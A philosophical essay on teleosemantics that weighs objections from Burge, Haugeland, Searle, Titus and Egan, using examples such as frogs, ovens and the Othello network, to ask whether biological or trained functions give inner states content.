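Mann and Pain agree with critics that a correlation doesn't become content just by acquiring a function. A tree's rings correlate with its age, but they can't be false. Someone can misread them, but the tree didn't produce them for a reader. A honeybee's dance can be false, because dancers and followers evolved together. The followers' behaviour determines which place each dance is supposed to correspond to, namely where they will find food if they follow it. A dance that sends them to an empty field is therefore false. If a bee dances carelessly but happens to indicate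 a place with food, the dance is true even though the bee didn't work properly, so truth on this account is more than proper functioning. Mann and Pain add that critics who say this still isn't truth rarely explain what is missing.

Mann and Pain illustrate the problem of fineness of grain with a man called Fred, who reads that Mark Twain has died and is only mildly interested. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a much-loved neighbour, has died, and Fred is upset. Fred doesn't know that the two names belong to one man. His two beliefs are true in exactly the same circumstances, so a theory based only on when beliefs are true seems unable to explain why only the second upsets him. Many philosophers conclude that the beliefs must differ in content. Mann and Pain instead say that the beliefs differ in vehicle. Fred has two mental files for one man, and only the file labelled "Clemens"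 is connected to his affection for his neighbour.

This reply is good enough for frogs, since we have no reason to think that a frog has two ways of thinking about the same fly. For people it has a drawback, because it implies that how Fred thinks of his neighbour is not part of what he thinks. But Fodor explained such cases in much the same way, by appealing to different mental symbols, so his argument gives Hutto and Myin less support than they need.

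### Can selection favour accuracy?

Tyler Burge accepts that perception represents the world accurately or inaccurately, but denies that biological function can explain this. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge describes a "root mismatch" between accuracy and biological success. Biological success is a practical matter of surviving and reproducing, while accuracy is a relation between a representation and what it represents. An animal in danger benefits from running away, not from the accuracy in itself. So the function of a state that we call a predator detector is to start an escape, not to detect predators. An animal that flees from every rustle can therefore succeed biologically even when its perceptions are wrong.

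Graham (2014), in *The Function of Perception*, reconstructs the argument and finds a hidden premise, that a trait's function must be an effect that furthers fitness in itself. Surviving and reproducing would pass this test, but citing them doesn't explain how an animal survives. Pumping blood would fail it, because pumping helps an animal only if the blood carries something its tissues need. If pumping can still be a function because of what it leads to, then so can accuracy. Graham accepts that evolution doesn't favour accuracy for its own sake, but thinks vision helps us survive by being accurate.

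Burge could answer that pumping is something the heart does, whereas accuracy isn't something a perception does. Vicente takes this answer seriously in *Burge on representation and biological function*. A chameleon's skin was selected for matching its background because the match itself hides the animal. A perceptual state doesn't benefit the animal directly, and selection acts only on the behaviour it causes. Vicente replies with an idea from Fred Dretske. Suppose a state tends to occur when there is a sudden change nearby, and selection recruits it to make the animal flee. It was worth recruiting only because it indicated such changes. One process of selection therefore gives the state two functions, to indicate changes and to cause fleeing, and the state can succeed at one while failing at the other. This seems right to me. Burge has shown that accuracy and benefit are different, but selection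 can still give a state the function of being accurate.

Mann and Pain also cite attempts to derive standards of accuracy from practical ones. A monkey that hears rustles in the grass illustrates how this could work. Suppose that being caught costs 1 and fleeing costs t, and that t varies from one occasion to the next, with every value between 0 and 1 equally common. The monkey estimates the chance of a predator as q, and flees whenever q is greater than t. Compare it with a monkey that always knows whether a predator is there. When there is a predator, our monkey loses an extra 1 − t each time t is above q, which averages (1 − q)²/2. When there is no predator, it wastes t each time t is below q, which averages q²/2. Both results fit one formula:

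average avoidable loss = (y − q)²/2

where y is 1 if there is a predator and 0 if there isn't. Statisticians use (y − q)², the Brier score, to measure the accuracy of forecasts. The example mentions only the costs of fleeing and being caught, but the monkey's losses turn out to be proportional to its inaccuracy. The result depends on the variety of the monkey's decisions. If fleeing always cost the same, the monkey would need only to be on the right side of one threshold, and constant false alarms could again be the best policy.

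The philosopher John Haugeland raised a different problem, about whether a whole species can be mistaken. In his example, some birds live among butterflies, and most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds have evolved a detector that stops them from eating yellow butterflies, but it also responds to a pattern of red and green stripes, and the striped butterflies are safe to eat. Haugeland argued that we can't say the birds mistake the stripes for yellow. A single bird can be abnormal for its species, but the detector responds to stripes in every normal bird, so biology provides no standard by which all of them are wrong.

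A theory like Millikan's can answer this, because it bases the signal's content on when the signal benefits the system that uses it, rather than on what normally triggers the detector. The bird's feeding system benefits from the signal only when the butterfly is poisonous. If the signal means *poisonous*, every bird in the species is wrong about the striped butterflies, even though Haugeland is right that they don't mistake the stripes for yellow. Haugeland also thought that genuine representation requires a commitment to objects behaving consistently, so that one can check a butterfly's colour in several ways and expect the results to agree. Mann and Pain reply that Haugeland never rules out explaining this commitment in terms of functions acquired through learning or culture.

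Training for accuracy does less to avoid Burge's mismatch for a system's inner states than one might expect, because the objective directly rewards accuracy only in a network's outputs. Training shaped the letter network's hidden activations as a means to better predictions, much as selection shaped the frog's eye as a means to better feeding. If Burge's argument worked for perception, it would work for these activations, with prediction in place of fitness. Graham's reply also works for them, since the activations improve the predictions by matching the hidden process.

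### Thermostats and ovens

If selection for success is enough, then perhaps too many things have content. Consider an oven with a standard industrial controller, which sets the heating power u by the rule

u = Kₚe + Kᵢ∫e dt + K_d de/dt

Here e is the gap between the target temperature and the measured one. The middle term adds up this gap over time, and the last responds to how fast it is changing. Engineers tune the three constants until the oven holds its temperature well. Once the oven is steady at 200 degrees, the gap and its rate of change are both zero, so all the power comes from the middle term. That power must equal the heat escaping through the walls, say 1,000 watts. The controller therefore stores a number that matches the heat loss and uses it to keep the temperature steady. It does this because engineers tuned it to work well. If someone leaves the door ajar and the loss jumps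 to 1,500 watts, the oven cools, and for a while the stored number stays near 1,000 and is false by the standards of several theories.

Some philosophers accept this result. Vicente, explaining Dretske's view, notes that a temperature detector acquires the function of indicating temperature when someone makes it part of a thermostat. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that representation may come in degrees, and that robot vacuum cleaners may partly meet some of the conditions for it, although language models meet them much better. The result is also less absurd than it sounds, because having content in this sense doesn't require understanding anything. Still, an engineer can explain why the oven cooled by saying that the stored number lagged behind the heat loss, and calling the number false adds little to this explanation.

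Other philosophers add conditions. Burge objects that theories based on function blur the difference between detecting and perceiving, and he requires perceptual constancy. For example, we still see a cup as blue when a change in lighting alters the light reaching our eyes. A simple thermostat responds only to the temperature of its own sensor, so it can't correct for a lamp that is warming the sensor. Vicente accepts that the difference is large, but argues that it could be one of degree, or between two kinds of biological function. Others might require that a state serve many tasks, like the monkey's estimate, or that the system learn from its errors, as in Buckner's theory.

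| System | Tuned or selected match | One state serves many tasks | Same estimate from varied evidence | Goes on learning from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Oven controller | Yes | No | No | Only by updating one number |
| Othello network after training | Yes | No, only predicting moves | Yes, different games can lead to the same board | No |
| Rat with a map of an arena | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

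These conditions exclude different systems, so it matters which one we add. The Othello network meets the condition of varied evidence but not that of continued learning. The oven controller fails the first but arguably meets the second, since it keeps adjusting its number until the error disappears, though it never changes how it responds to errors.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what gives it its particular content. Flexible use and constancy are plausible answers to the first question. They don't explain what makes a state wrong on a given occasion, because a flexible system with no standard of success would just behave in varied ways. Someone who adds these conditions to exclude ovens still needs function, or something like it, to explain error.

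### Whose standard of success?

The engineers chose the oven's target of 200 degrees, and nothing goes badly for the oven if it cools. The philosopher John Searle turned this sort of observation into a general objection, holding that nature contains causes but no functions until someone assigns them. On his view, we say hearts are for pumping because we value survival, and if we valued thumping noises above everything else, we would say hearts were for thumping. If functions depend on minds in this way, they can't explain minds. A commenter on the post by Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argues that any meaning in language models comes from people, because people write the training texts, set the targets and interpret the outputs.

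Defenders of teleosemantics reply that a statement about its function only describes the heart's history, which our values can't change. Searle could still object to calling the history a "function", but teleosemanticists could drop the word and base content on the history itself.

Human values are part of a trained network's history. But as with the sheepdog and its breeders, a state can exist because of people's choices without depending on their interpretation of it. In the Othello experiments, the researchers set the task and looked for states that tracked black and white discs, but the network's simplest code distinguished "mine" from "yours". If those states mean anything, their meaning doesn't come from anyone's intentions, because nobody had thought of coding the discs that way.

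Searle's objection has more force for goals than for beliefs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that when a language model works as an agent, writing and testing software over many steps, a user's prompt sets its objective, so any desires we attribute to it are parasitic on the user's instructions. But suppose the agent keeps a record of which tests have failed. Whether that record is right depends on the tests, whoever wanted the software. (Searle also tied meaning to consciousness, and if that is correct, no history of training could be enough by itself.)

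### Reflecting meaning without representing it

*Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (Titus, 2024) argues that language models reflect meaning without having states that are there to represent it, much as the wear on a library's books reflects what readers like but isn't there to record their tastes. Titus's example, Word2Vec, gives "policeman" and "man" similar vectors because both words fit in places such as "The … found the suspect". It was trained to give similar vectors to words that appear in similar positions in text. Those words tend to have similar meanings only because people place words according to what they mean.

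Titus proposes the Functioning Criterion, under which a system has semantic understanding only if the meanings of its states help to explain how it works and what it does. Understanding is more than content, but the criterion is also relevant to content because applying it means working out whether a model's processing depends on meanings or only on the statistics of where words appear. Titus concludes that the statistics explain the processing better, because training optimised the models to predict text, and that the further training behind ChatGPT probably didn't change this.

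*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* replies to arguments of this kind that human brains also learn from statistical patterns, and that representing the world could be a good way to predict words. This shows only that models could represent the world. The Othello network provides better evidence, because it relied on its internal record of the discs even for boards that no legal game can produce, where the statistics of past games are a poor guide. Othello moves aren't words, but *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also describes a 2025 study of language that traced the steps inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same internal features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate circuits for each language handled only the last step. French and Chinese words rarely occur in the same sentences, so similarity of position isn't an obvious explanation. A defender of Titus could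 still attribute the shared features to translated texts, or to similar patterns of use across languages.

Titus accepts that research on a model's inner workings could settle the matter. One method compares a network's internal steps with the steps of a procedure defined in terms of meaning. Titus considers the method promising but thinks its application to BERT, an earlier language model, did not provide strong evidence. The disagreement is therefore about what particular models do. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* suggests looking at cases where relying on statistics would give a different result from relying on content, and cites 2024 studies in which models reasoned worse once a problem no longer fitted common associations. Those models are well out of date. People also reason worse about unfamiliar material, and we don't conclude that their thoughts lack content.

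### How did organised use begin?

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* mainly objects that teleosemantics takes the organised use of states for granted. The paper argues that some assumptions are worse than others, even though every theory has to leave something unexplained. Geneticists could take genes for granted while explaining inheritance, because the chemistry of genes was a separate question. But the paper argues that explaining the first representation by appeal to states that already guide behaviour is like explaining the first replicator by appeal to replication. Saying that the organisation is innate leaves open how the animal's ancestors acquired it.

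"Use" has two senses here. The paper's argument concerns use that is sensitive to what a state is about, and teleosemantics would presuppose content if it presupposed that kind of use. But selection has only two requirements, and both can be stated without referring to content. One part of a system has to respond to a state in another part, and the response has to work better when the state matches the world.

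A network in training illustrates how such use can begin. At first its weights are random, and its later layers respond haphazardly to its earlier ones. Each training step adjusts both slightly to reduce the error. After enough steps, the later layers depend on states that match something in the world. No training step refers to what any state means. We may not be able to say exactly when the organised use began, just as we can't say exactly when a patch of light-sensitive cells became an eye.

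The paper would reply that this describes a physical change without explaining why the result is a representation and not just an encoding of statistics. It is fair to demand that explanation, but any theory of content tries to provide one, and the demand doesn't show that teleosemantics' explanation is circular. How the first living things came to use their internal states is still a good question, and evolutionary history may answer it without a new theory of content.

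### Content as a useful description

All of these arguments assume there is a fact about whether the frog's state or the oven's number has content. But on Daniel Dennett's view, which philosophers call interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in complex ways that we explain best by ascribing them. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Beyond that explanation, there is no hidden fact about whether the system *really* has beliefs. Dennett took the same attitude to natural selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sometimes wrote as if "Mother Nature" had purposes, at a time when he also seemed to regard our own purposes as tools of explanation.

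Interpretationism accommodates thermostats easily, since Dennett saw only a difference of degree between them and us. Its main weakness for our question is that it concerns whole systems and their behaviour. An enormous table listing a legal reply to every sequence of Othello moves would behave just like a perfect network. Interpretationism gives us no reason to treat the two differently, even though only the network has an internal record of the board that researchers can change.

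Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, defends a deflationary view of inner states, denying that a representation stands in any special relation to the thing it represents. The same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and our reasons for ascribing content are always pragmatic. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents this as an alternative both to realism about content and to treating content as a fiction. Egan is a realist about the vehicles of content, so in the Othello network the vectors and the calculations performed on them would be real. We would say that a vector means "this disc is mine" because we want to explain how the network plays legal moves. When researchers flip the disc, the vector would be wrong relative to that purpose, and there would be no further fact about whether it is wrong.

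In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies call Egan's two commitments "uneasy bedfellows". One reason for unease is that scientists often need a hypothesis about content to find the vehicle. In the Othello network, researchers found the simplest code only by looking for "mine" and "yours". If our interests alone determined the content, it would be surprising that one choice of content worked so much better. Egan could reply that the choice revealed a real pattern in the vectors, but that the pattern isn't content.

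*Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if talk of representation is only convenient labelling, deflationists have given up the main reason for positing mental representations, and some forms of cognition have no content, as Hutto and Myin claim. This inference seems reasonable for content as Hutto and Myin understand it. But a deflationist still has to explain why it is useful to ascribe content to the Othello network and not to a candle flame. Presumably part of the explanation is that the network's states match the board and later layers depend on the match. Teleosemanticists would add that training favoured this arrangement because it worked, and they identify content with facts of this kind. Egan accepts that such facts can make an ascription useful but doesn't identify them with content, so her view differs less from theirs than it first appears.

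### Which disagreements are about facts?

Titus's dispute with defenders of language models is largely about facts. They disagree about whether changing a model's internal states affects its answers as a difference in meaning would, or whether word statistics explain the effects better. Questions about what a training process favoured are also largely factual, and researchers can answer them by comparing models with different training histories, even if the experiments are difficult.

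It is harder to tell whether the dispute about the frog is only about words. Mann and Pain worry that it may be "purely verbal", because both sides agree that the frog's visual system and its snapping reflex evolved together, and that the signal between them sometimes fails. They think the requirement of fineness of grain gives the two sides a real disagreement. But that requirement seems to me to concern what "content" should mean, namely whether a state must be as subtle as a human belief to deserve the word. The oven is similar, since everyone can agree on its number, heat loss and tuning. Some choices of words are still better than others. If we call the oven's number false, we should expect correcting it to 1,500 watts to stop the oven from cooling, and it would, but we shouldn't expect the oven to draw conclusions from the correction.

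Baker and colleagues argue that different concepts of representation suit different research projects, and that none is simply more correct than the others. An engineer who wants to know whether a network has kept some information needs only a correlation. Someone who wants to explain why a particular answer was wrong needs to know what information the network used and what counts as an error. Dennett and Egan think that such purposes are our only reason to ascribe content.

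Burge would object to sorting the disputes in this way. He thinks perceptual psychology is a successful science that has discovered that representation is a real kind, so we can't simply choose where to draw the boundary between detecting and perceiving. Papineau's comparison with water has a similar consequence, though he thinks a history of selection is what defines the kind. Whether such a kind exists is partly an empirical question, and there are now trained networks with only some of the features that occur together in animals.
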